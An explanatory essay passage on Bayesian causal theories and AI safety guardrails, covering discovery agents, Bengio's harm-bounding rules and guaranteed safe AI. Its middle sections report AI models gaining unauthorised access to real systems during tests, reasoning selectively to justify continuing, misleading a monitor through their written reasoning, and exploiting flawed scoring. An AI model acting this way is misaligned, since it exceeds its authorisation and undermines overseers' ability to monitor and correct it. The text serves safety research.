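Murphy used this method for simulated neurons. The main chemistry runs used a cheaper approximation, the Bayesian information criterion. With $N$ measurements, $C$ fitted constants and a total squared error of RSS, a theory's weight is proportional to $e^{-\text{BIC}/2}$, where

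$$\text{BIC} = N \ln(\text{RSS}/N) + C \ln N$$

After 25 measurements, each extra constant divides a theory's weight by five, so the constant has to reduce the squared error by about 12% to be worth including.

### Choosing the next experiment

The most informative experiment is the one whose result the current theories disagree about most, an idea that Dennis Lindley put into mathematics in 1956. The expected information about which theory $m$ is true is

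$$H(Y) - \sum_m P(m \mid D)\, H(Y \mid m)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the total uncertainty about the result, and the second is what would remain if we knew the true theory.

If theories A and B from earlier each have a probability of 50%, and setting $X$ to 1 makes $Y$ equal 1 with probability 0.8 under A and 0.5 under B, the formula gives 0.93 − 0.86 = 0.07 bits. Deciding between two equally probable theories takes one bit, so a single experiment provides only a small part of the information needed, and one more passive observation provides none.

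Exact calculation is slow for complicated theories, so Murphy's agent instead maximises the variance between the theories' predictions, the same quantity used to measure disagreement about the tank at night. Suppose one theory predicts a reaction speed of $C$ at concentration $C$, and another predicts $C/(1 + C)$, which levels off. At a concentration of 0.03 they predict 0.030 and 0.029, which no ordinary instrument could tell apart. At a concentration of 3 they predict 3 and 0.75, so the agent would measure there.

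In the last part of the cycle, the program checks for misspecification by testing whether the best theory on its list fits the measurements. If that theory's typical error is too large, the language model receives the data and the current theories' errors, and suggests six more theories. In one of Murphy's examples, this happened after 6 measurements and again after 15. The second round produced a formula that cut the error sharply.

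The check can be slow to react because it uses the median error, which one surprising result barely changes. The program also assigns no probability to theories nobody has proposed. And when the language model picks a constant's range after seeing the data, a narrow range around the best fit can inflate the theory's weight.

### What the agent achieved

| | After 20 measurements | After 25 measurements |
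|---|---|---|
| Model Discovery Agent | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 15.8% | 15.8% |

The figures are the share of runs in which the final formula accurately predicted results under new conditions. LLM-AutoSciLab, the system from the original benchmark, combines a language model with a program that searches for formulas. Murphy's agent also beat a language model that saw the same measurements and predicted the results directly.

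After 15 measurements, the agent's pass rate was 33 percentage points higher with the language model's suggestions than with the nine textbook formulas alone. All of that gain came from the 48 reactions whose true formula was not among the nine.

In a smaller test, designed experiments also cut the squared error, by 69% compared with random ones, or by 87% when sequential Monte Carlo supplied the weights. But the approximation that needs less computation had only a third of the error of sequential Monte Carlo, which counts against the expectation that more careful Bayesian calculation gives better predictions. Murphy points out that the two versions also differed in their priors and in how they treated the constants, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

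In chemistry, the agent made predictions using only the theory with the highest weight. Its success there is evidence that rival theories help a learner choose experiments, but it didn't test averaging over theories. Murphy did use averaging in a test with simulated diabetes patients, where the agent predicted glucose much better than simpler methods but was no better at predicting insulin. In one patient, disagreement between theories accounted for 38% of the predicted variance after two recorded episodes but less than 0.001% after six, because one theory then had 99.8% of the weight. Murphy doesn't report whether such confidence was justified.

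The agent's formulas could also pass despite being wrong. One that passed was the correct law multiplied by three unnecessary factors. LLM-AutoSciLab's formula for the same reaction raised temperature to the power of 25.8 and failed badly. But LLM-AutoSciLab passed on another reaction where Murphy's agent failed.

### One theory or several

*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a bigger role, having it maintain six structural causal models of the system under study. In each round, the language model looks for an experiment for which the six models predict different results, and writes down the predictions before seeing the result. It then describes in words what each model got wrong, and repairs the model by changing an arrow, a latent variable, an equation or a constant. A repaired model stays only if it still accounts for all the earlier experiments.

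The main test was DiscoverPhysics, a set of 22 simulated worlds whose laws of motion differ from the familiar ones. With GPT-5.5, EvoSCM solved a world on the first attempt 56% of the time, compared with 7% for both the benchmark's own agent and ModelSMC. In one world, EvoSCM began with a force that weakened in proportion to distance. By round 30 it had added a factor that weakens the force further at long range, and by round 59 it had added a correction at very short range, which gave it the true law.

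Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version, with GPT-5.5 | Score for explaining the law | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Six causal models | 75.1% | 0.0003 |
| Four causal models | 74.9% | 0.0003 |
| One causal model | 63.3% | 0.0068 |
| Hypotheses written as ordinary text | 48.2% | 0.0782 |
| Random experiments | 47.5% | 0.1050 |
| The benchmark's own agent | 51.6% | 0.0283 |

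This is some of the most direct evidence so far that keeping several causal theories helps a learner. Increasing the number of theories from one to four cut the prediction error by a factor of about 25, and adding more than four did not reduce it further. Writing the hypotheses as explicit causal models mattered even more. With random experiments, EvoSCM did worse than the agent it was meant to improve on.

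EvoSCM's results are weaker evidence for Bayes' rule, because it keeps or discards its models and combines the survivors' predictions, without calculating a posterior as Murphy's agent does. Having a good set of competing models may matter more than weighting them exactly, at least when experiments are easy to run, as they were here because all the tests took place in simulations.

Qwen3.6, a smaller language model, solved none of the worlds by itself, but it solved 40% at the first attempt when given causal models that GPT-5.6-Sol had worked out. Those causal models contain most of the answer, so the result mainly confirms that another program can read and use them, which it could not do with knowledge stored in a network's weights.

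### Right answers from wrong graphs

DiscoverPhysics scores an agent's explanation as well as its predictions. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two more strictly. Its agents investigate imaginary crystals with three to seven properties, linked by a randomly generated causal model, so what an agent has read about real crystals won't help. An agent gets some past measurements, can adjust the properties of one crystal, and must predict the resonance frequency of another. It must also write down its causal graph, which a program compares with the true one.

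The score for the graph is F1, which combines the share of the agent's arrows that are correct with the share of the true arrows that it found. It runs from 0 to 1. For GPT-5.2 at high effort, with six properties:

| | Correct predictions | F1 for the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Past measurements only | 92% | 0.47 |
| Measurements and its own experiments | 80% | 0.80 |

The agent was right more often when it couldn't experiment, but its graphs were much worse. One explanation is that guessing the ward from complete hospital records requires only the link between fever and ward, so the direction of the arrow between infection and fever makes no difference. The F1 score counts all the arrows, including those the prediction doesn't need. An agent can therefore answer the question correctly and still be wrong about what would happen if somebody changed one of the other properties.

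Many agents also stopped too soon, leaving about half of their permitted experiments unused whether they succeeded or failed. CausaLab's project page, *Can an LLM agent discover a causal law*, reports that the final theory matched the agent's own data 90.8% of the time in successful runs and 45.6% of the time in failed ones. In many failed runs, then, the agent already had the evidence to reject its theory. A single instruction to check the theory against the data before answering raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy with four properties from 48% to 60%.

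Murphy's program runs the same kind of check in code after every experiment, so a language model can't skip it. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.2, including the ones Murphy and Zhao used, so CausaLab's scores are probably out of date, but the distinction between a correct answer and a correct graph still applies.

### Can a system learn causes from text?

A common objection to using language models in this way is that they learn by observing text, without intervening in anything, so the causal hierarchy theorem seems to imply that they can't learn causes. Yang and colleagues mention a related worry that a model may be a "causal parrot" that repeats causal statements from its training text.

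The first objection leaves out the experimental results that text contains. Someone who trusts the report "we set $X$ to 1 ten times, and $Y$ was 1 in eight of them" can update on it exactly as the experimenter did, which in the earlier example made theory A 6.9 times as probable relative to theory B. The reader has only observed a sentence, but the sentence describes an intervention. The theorem limits what anyone can infer from observations of $X$ and $Y$, and a library also holds the results of many experiments.

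However, a report is weaker evidence when the learner can't fully trust it. Suppose one researcher in five would have reported eight out of ten whatever happened. Theory A then gives the report a probability of 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 = 0.44, and theory B gives it 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.24. The report now favours theory A by a factor of only 1.9. A learner that gets evidence from text therefore needs a theory of how reports are produced, as well as theories of what they describe.

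A system trained on records can also learn how to experiment. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents only to imitate recordings of an expert who ran experiments and then used the results. When the agents could act for themselves, they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in the recordings. CausaLab's results suggest the same, since GPT-5.2 recovered most of the structure of crystals that no text describes. But it did so by running experiments, and its developers had trained it on more than plain text.

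A direct test would train two models on text about an invented world, one on reports of experiments and the other only on observations, and then ask both about new interventions. None of these studies did that. The closest was a version of CausaLab in which GPT-5-mini received the results of a well-chosen series of experiments instead of running its own. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 90% with four properties and from 24% to 44% with six, so it clearly learned something from experiments it had only read about, although its graphs got worse.

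Yang and colleagues conclude that reading about interventions can't replace choosing them. For a Bayesian learner it could, because Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whoever chose the experiments, as long as the choice used only information the learner also has. The series used experiments that leave few graphs possible, so the results should have contained the evidence about the arrows. More likely, GPT-5-mini used the results to fit an equation for the frequency and made little use of them to work out the rest of the graph.

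## Why wrong generalisation is treated as a safety problem

GPT-5-mini's wrong graphs hurt nobody, because nobody acted on them. Bengio's safety argument concerns systems whose mistakes would have consequences, such as an AI that has to judge whether a proposed action is dangerous. It goes like this:

1. Many causal theories fit any set of observations, even an infinite one.
2. Ordinary training may produce a system that relies on just one of them, without showing which.
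3. Theories that agree about the data can disagree about what an action would do in new conditions.
4. The system may therefore be confidently wrong about whether an action is harmful.
5. A posterior over causal theories would contain the disagreement, so the system could hold back when some of the theories predict major harm.

The causal hierarchy theorem strongly supports the claim that several theories can fit the same observations. Experiments would rule some of them out, but Bengio points out that we can't experiment on everything. For example, we can't move the sun. It is less certain that a network trained in the ordinary way relies on only one of these theories. Bengio says only that networks "could" do this, and a large network may in effect combine several.

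Testing doesn't easily catch the resulting mistakes. Bengio calls current safety evaluations spot checks, because testers try a finite number of questions and the system will get others in use. If two theories agree on every test question, a perfect score is no evidence about which one the system relies on. People also have to judge whether each answer could do harm, which limits how many they can check. Bengio therefore wants an automatic check on every action, in the situation where the system proposes it.

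A posterior exposes the disagreement only if misspecification or a poor approximation hasn't left out the theory that predicts the harm.

### The brake light and the coin

In 2019, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described *causal confusion*, a failure of programs that learn by imitating an expert. Their example was a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The driver brakes because of what is on the road, but a program that learns from recordings may treat the light as the reason to brake.

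Suppose the driver brakes for 20 consecutive video frames out of every 200, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends, so it matches the driver 99% of the time. But a car that follows this rule will never brake, because the light is off when it sets out and only comes on after the car brakes.

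De Haan and colleagues' remedy partly resembled the Bayesian one. They trained a network that could act according to many different causal graphs, then questioned the expert or did trial runs to find the right graph.

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin. The agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles skilfully. Langosco and colleagues called this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent kept its abilities but used them for the wrong goal. Getting the coin and going right earned the same reward on every training level, so more training on those levels couldn't have distinguished between the two goals. Placing the coin at random in some training levels made the failure less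 common.

A better causal theory would fix the car, which has learned the wrong explanation of why drivers brake. It might not fix the CoinRun agent, which could represent the coin's location accurately and still run past it. The designers would have learned from a posterior over possible goals that their levels were ambiguous, but the posterior would not have changed what the agent pursued.

### Readable theories and more computing power

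Advocates also hope that people will be able to read the theories. Bengio suggests that a system could present them in pieces comparable to scientific papers, written in ordinary language, mathematics or code. Current models, by contrast, may be getting harder to read. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor it by reading its written reasoning may miss more.

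A readable theory is useful for safety only if the system's predictions come from it. People could read only a tiny fraction of the theories in a large posterior, although they could concentrate on the ones that predict harm.

The other hope is that safety would improve with computing power. Bengio says that as these networks grow and train for longer, they are guaranteed to converge on the Bayesian answers. If so, the investment that makes a system more capable would also make its warnings more accurate. This would be an advantage over safety methods that have to catch up with each new model. However, the Bayesian answer can be wrong, as in the fair coin example.

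### Signs that the surroundings were real

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

Anthropic's first explanation, in July, was that the models seemed to believe their targets were part of a simulation. That would be a simple case of wrong generalisation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects this biases its models towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure.

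Even a strong bias of this kind should give way to evidence. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 comparable situations in training were simulated, and a model then notices several independent signs that are each ten times as likely in a real setting:

| Signs noticed | Probability that the setting is real |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 50% |

These numbers are invented, but a cautious system would stop well before the last row. The actual runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the models saw considerable evidence that they were on the real internet.

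By September, Anthropic had changed its explanation. It concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had shown *biased reasoning*, meaning that they interpreted evidence selectively to justify what they were doing. It also said that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models wrote. The three incidents it studied in depth support Bengio's argument to different degrees.

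Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This fits the argument well, because the model relied on one explanation and rarely questioned it. If it had also seriously considered that the company might have nothing to do with the exercise, it would have had a reason to stop.

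An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet. It later recognised its mistake and stopped. In most of Anthropic's re-runs it carried on, so the fact that it stopped the first time may have been luck.

Claude Mythos 5 fits the argument least well. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, but separate copies shown the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to identify the system as real. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the system was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. A better estimate of whether the setting was real might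 therefore have made little difference to its actions.

### How far alignment training carries over

Developers mostly try to prevent harmful behaviour by training models on examples of good conduct, but those examples fit more than one rule. A model that refuses to blackmail an engineer in a thousand stories may have learned a general principle, or it may have learned only to refuse in stories of that type.

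In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could do something unethical to reach its goal. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%. But training on dilemmas so similar to the test did not improve the model's results in separate audits.

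Examples in which a *user* faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice worked better, producing the same improvement on the test with one twenty-eighth of the data. The resulting model also did best on a broader audit. This is encouraging because giving advice in a conversation is very different from acting alone with access to tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 models had misbehaved mainly because their safety training included almost no situations in which they acted alone with tools, so they relied on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

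A model's earlier training can also determine which rule it learns from the examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training and found that they could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had trained on before. The documents acted like a prior in Bayes' rule, determining which of the values consistent with the later data each model adopted.

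Lindsey was less hopeful, writing in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' results are compatible with this. They found that some training carries over surprisingly well, but they can't fully explain why their best methods work, which makes it hard to know when those methods will fail.

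Anthropic's newer models seem to have improved. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always said first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to tell how they would behave in a real one.

These experiments are good evidence that wrong generalisation is a practical problem in current models. None of them used a posterior over causal theories, so they don't show whether one would solve the problem.

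### Capable systems with unwanted goals

The main objection to Bengio's argument is that the greatest danger may come from AI systems that understand their situation perfectly well. Training tends to correct mistaken beliefs, because a system that mispredicts the world fails at its tasks. An unwanted goal doesn't have to cause such failures. The CoinRun agent, for example, could learn to predict every detail of the game and still run past the coin.

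An AI capable of taking over the world would presumably know that people don't want it to. If it did so anyway, it would not be because it had confused one causal theory with another. A better causal theory would make such a system more dangerous by helping it find effective plans that its overseers won't notice.

A small calculation separates the two problems. Suppose an agent values completing its task at 1 and counts harm to real people as a loss of $w$. If the probability that its action would harm real people is $p$, it goes ahead when

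$$1 - p\,w > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{1}{w}$$

An agent with $w = 100$ stops once $p$ exceeds 1%, while one with $w = 1.05$ continues until $p$ exceeds 95%. A good posterior makes $p$ more accurate but does not change $w$. Mythos 5 behaved much like an agent with a low $w$, since it continued as the evidence mounted and stopped only when no doubt was left. It is also possible that its estimate of $p$ stayed too low. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity weakly suggests that it was less confident than it claimed.

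The objection is mostly about future systems, and Mythos 5 is still a long way from the ones it describes. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models in the incidents pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to hide what they were doing. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is very worried about later ones.

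Other defences may not last either. *Returning to ARC*, an essay about alignment research, notes that even people who are optimistic about monitoring AI systems, controlling them or changing their incentives typically expect these defences to fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone shows it to them. Nobody knows how far away that point is.

### Bengio's diagnosis

Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), also puts the blame on goals. Language models first learn to imitate human text, which people wrote while pursuing goals of their own, so the models pick up patterns of goal-seeking. Developers then use rewards to train them to solve problems, complete tasks and please human raters. The trained system goes on behaving as if it were still earning rewards. (Bengio stresses that words like "seek" are shorthand for this,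 and don't imply consciousness.)

Training can give a system goals that nobody chose. Raters often prefer flattery to the truth, so a system may learn to flatter them. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal, so a system may pursue them without being told to. According to Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)*, Bengio also warns that trainers may reward one behaviour while thinking they are rewarding another, as happened in CoinRun. Larger models trained for longer will be better at finding ways to reach their goals, so Bengio expects that misbehaviour could become more severe unless developers change how they train their most advanced models.

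Anthropic's experiments partly support this. The company built a simplified simulation of another incident, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked an outside company. None of eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack, but a version Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored did so in 38% of runs. However, biased reasoning did not become more common as reward training went on, and Anthropic couldn't find a single cause for it.

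If the diagnosis is right, giving a goal-seeking agent a posterior over causal theories would not make it safe. Bengio therefore accepts much of the objection and responds by assigning prediction and action to separate systems. Bengio and colleagues distinguish honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent, and propose a predictor with no stake in the outcome. Bengio's *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* suggests using such a predictor to monitor untrusted agents and reject dangerous outputs. In the calculation above, the predictor would supply $p$ and people would choose the threshold, so whether the agent acts would no longer depend on its own $w$.

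This is a reasonable answer for agents that somebody monitors, provided the predictor has no goals and can foresee harms that people would miss. It doesn't address agents whose developers don't use a monitor, a problem Bengio treats as political.

An agent can also mislead its monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A Bayesian monitor should give very little weight to an agent's claim that it is in a simulation. If an agent would write "this is a simulation" 90% of the time in a simulation and 85% of the time in the real world, the statement multiplies the odds of a simulation by only about 1.06. But to estimate those percentages, the monitor needs an accurate theory of why agents write what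 they write.

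## Rejecting actions that a plausible theory calls harmful

A monitor with a good posterior over theories still needs a rule for blocking actions, because the theories will usually assign different probabilities of harm to the same action. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024, published 2025), Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right about the world, though nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the majority can approve an action that the right member would have called dangerous. Using the highest probability of harm that any member gives avoids this mistake, because it is at least as high as the right member's. But theories aren't equally credible, and if every conceivable theory could block actions, an agent could do almost nothing. The monitor therefore has to use the posterior to decide which theories to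 consider.

### World model, specification and verifier

The rules are meant to form part of *guaranteed safe AI*, the family of approaches introduced in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Such a system has a quantitative safety guarantee, which depends on three components. The *world model* describes mathematically what would happen after each possible output. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

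David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and their co-authors argue that testing alone can't provide such a guarantee. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

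In Bengio's version, the posterior over theories is the world model. The specification is a yes-or-no variable called "harm", to which every theory assigns a probability. The verifier calculates an upper limit on the probability of harm for each proposed action, and the guardrail blocks the action if that limit exceeds a threshold. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades verifiers from 0 to 10. A method whose estimates merely converge as computing power grows is at level 6, and strong guarantees need at least level 8. Bengio's approach would presumably start at level 6, since it relies on a neural network to approximate the posterior.

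One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues reply that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If a system provably behaves well for 100 steps in the model, and the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, the system should behave well in reality with probability at least 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate models are possible. This reply is weaker, because the accurate model might exist only inside the dangerous AI.

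### Two rules and three theories

Suppose an agent proposes to delete an old hospital database, and there are three theories about who uses it:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| A few staff consult it | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.0050 |
| The pharmacy's software reads it every night | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.0300 |

The last column adds up to the average probability of harm, about 0.036.

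Bengio and colleagues propose two alternatives to this average. The first, which we can call the *largest-contribution rule*, finds the theory that contributes most to the average and returns that theory's own probability of harm:

$$\tilde{\tau} = \arg\max_\tau\; P(\tau \mid D)\, P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau, D)$$

Here $\tau$ is a theory, $a$ is the action and $D$ is the data. The pharmacy theory contributes most, so the rule returns 0.6. If the deletion did cause harm, this theory would also become the most probable, with a posterior of 0.030/0.0357, or 84%.

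The other, the *shortlist rule*, ranks the theories from most to least probable. The theory in place $n$ makes the shortlist if

$$P(\tau_n \mid D) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(\tau_m \mid D)$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The rule then returns the highest probability of harm on the shortlist. In the example, the three theories have 0.70/0.70 = 1, 0.25/0.95 = 0.26 and 0.05/1 = 0.05 of the running total. An $\alpha$ of 0.1 therefore excludes the pharmacy theory, while an $\alpha$ of 0.04 includes it. With a threshold of 0.05, the results are:

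| Rule | Estimated probability of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.036 | Allow |
| Largest contribution | 0.6 | Block |
| Shortlist, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 0.02 | Allow |
| Shortlist, $\alpha$ = 0.04 | 0.6 | Block |

With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the shortlist rule returns a lower value than the average because it excludes the pharmacy theory. Taking the worst case is more cautious than averaging only if the shortlist is long enough.

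### Why the bounds hold

The guarantee for the largest-contribution rule assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It also requires that the theories are all different, that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that the true one has a prior above zero. Under these conditions, a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949 implies that the posterior of the true theory $\tau^*$ approaches 1. After some number of observations, it is therefore higher than that of any rival, and stays higher. Writing $h(\tau)$ for the probability of harm under $\tau$, we then have

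$$P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h(\tilde{\tau}) \;\ge\; P(\tilde{\tau} \mid D)\,h(\tilde{\tau}) \;\ge\; P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h(\tau^*)$$

The left inequality holds because the true theory has the highest posterior, and the right one holds because $\tilde{\tau}$ has the largest product. Dividing by $P(\tau^* \mid D)$ gives $h(\tilde{\tau}) \ge h(\tau^*)$, so the rule doesn't underestimate the true probability of harm.

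The theorem doesn't specify how many observations this takes. If the pharmacy theory were true but had a posterior of only 0.4%, it would contribute 0.0024 to the average, so the rule would pick the theory about a few staff instead and return 0.02. The independence assumption is also unrealistic for an agent, because its actions affect what it observes next.

The guarantee for the shortlist rule doesn't need independent data. Its proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true theory's posterior, $1/P(\tau^* \mid D)$, never rises on average when the true theory generates the data. Suppose theories A and B from earlier each have a prior of 0.5, and A is true. Setting $X$ to 1 makes $Y$ equal 1 with probability 0.8 under A and 0.5 under B. The inverse of A's posterior starts at 2. If $Y$ is 1, A's posterior rises to 0.615 and the inverse falls to 1.625. If $Y$ is 0, the posterior falls to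 0.286 and the inverse rises to 3.5. The average inverse is 0.8 × 1.625 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 2, the same as its starting value.

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if a positive quantity never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price. If a share had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20 times its current price at some point, you could make money on average by buying it now and selling it then, which is impossible if the price never rises on average.

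Applied to the inverse posterior, this means that with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. If

$$\alpha < \delta\, P(\tau^*)$$

the true theory then stays on the shortlist permanently, and the highest probability of harm on the list is at least the true one. This holds at every moment and for every action at once.

The limit on how far the true theory's posterior can fall is close to the best possible. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1% and gives a particular first observation a 5% chance, while the only other theory gives it a 100% chance. The two theories make the same predictions about everything afterwards. In the 5% of cases where that observation occurs, the true theory's posterior drops to about 0.05% and stays there.

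### How small alpha must be

If the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and we want 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Both values of $\alpha$ in the database example are far higher. If the three theories in that example started with equal priors, an $\alpha$ of 0.04 would give 88% confidence and an $\alpha$ of 0.1 only 70%.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that doesn't require a shortlist. The bound is the largest contribution divided by the product of $\delta$ and the true theory's prior. In the example this gives 0.03/0.0005 = 60, which is useless as an upper limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

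A prior based on description length makes the condition much harder to meet. If the true theory takes 100 bits to write down, its prior is roughly $2^{-100}$, and $\alpha$ must be below about $4 \times 10^{-32}$. A remark in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) suggests a solution. The system could first learn for a while under safe supervision, then treat its posterior as a new prior. By then the true theory's probability could be quite large.

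The shortlist is limited even when $\alpha$ is small. If $\alpha$ is 0.0005 and the most probable theory has probability 0.7, at most 714 theories can qualify. But a program has to find them among an astronomical number of candidates, which is much harder than approximating the posterior. Bengio suggests sampling theories on the assumption that the action *did* cause harm, much as people imagine what could go wrong. In the database example, 84% of such samples would be the pharmacy theory, compared with 5% of samples from the ordinary posterior. A mathematical proof that no plausible theory predicts harm would be better still, because a failed search is only weak evidence that no such theory exists.

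### Earlier pessimistic agents

Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that applies the same idea to all its decisions, with no separate guardrail. It collects world models, starting with the most probable, until they cover a fixed share $\beta$ of the posterior, then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. It can also ask a mentor, such as a human, to choose an action.

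Their main safety result is about events that have never happened before. For any such event $E$, imagine a world model that matches the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. Nothing the agent sees before $E$ can count against this model in comparison with the true one. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the model stays in the set the agent considers, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

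$$1 - \frac{1 - \beta}{w_E}$$

where $w_E$ is the prior of the imagined model. If $w_E$ is 0.001, then 95% assurance requires a $\beta$ of 99.995%. The designers don't have to describe $E$, or even think of it, as long as it isn't too complex for the agent's world models to detect. Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that it asks for help less and less often. But they have no limit on how long this takes, and the agent is intractable unless its set of world models is very simple.

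The shortlist comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which used it for a program that imitates a person. The program takes each action with the lowest probability that any theory on the shortlist assigns to the person taking it. When the theories disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the program asks the person with the remaining probability. Suppose there are two possible actions, and one theory gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 while the only other theory gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The program would take the first action 40% of the time, take the second 30% of the time, and ask the person the other 30% of the time.

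### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a game small enough for exact calculation. The agent repeatedly chooses among ten arms, like someone playing slot machines. It can see ten yes-or-no features of each arm. An arm's average reward is the number of its "yes" features that are on a hidden list, and each reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. There are $2^{10}$ = 1,024 possible lists, and the agent starts by treating them as equally likely.

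If a reward exceeds a certain limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The arms with the highest rewards are therefore also the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps, or if the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails at several thresholds: the two rules, the posterior average, and a "cheating" guardrail that is given the hidden list.

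| Guardrail | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|
| Cheating | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
| Posterior average | No deaths at low thresholds; frequent deaths at higher ones, and generally less reward than cheating |
| Largest contribution | Very cautious, like the shortlist rule with a low $\alpha$ |
| Shortlist, $\alpha$ near 0 | Rejects almost everything, so few deaths and little reward |
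| Shortlist, middling $\alpha$ | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Shortlist, $\alpha$ near 1 | Rarely rejects anything, so many deaths |

Riskier settings increased the reward up to a point, but at a threshold of 0.1, raising $\alpha$ too far reduced it because so many episodes ended early. Even the cheating guardrail can't prevent this, because the threshold applies to each action separately. Twenty-five actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

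The shortlist rule had no clear advantage over the plain average here, but the game favours averaging because the computer draws each hidden list from exactly the distribution that the agent uses as its prior. Among proposed actions with an average estimate of 3%, about 3% would therefore cause an explosion. A worst-case rule should be most useful when the prior is badly wrong, which the experiment didn't test.

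In a further test without a guardrail, Bengio and colleagues measured how often the highest estimate on the shortlist was at least the true probability of harm. With 1,024 equally likely lists, the theorem guarantees this at least $1 - 1024\alpha$ of the time, which guarantees nothing once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001. In practice, larger values of $\alpha$ gave high enough estimates much more often than guaranteed. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, a large $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low. The good overall figure came from less dangerous actions, where a correct estimate matters less.

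### If the true theory is not a candidate

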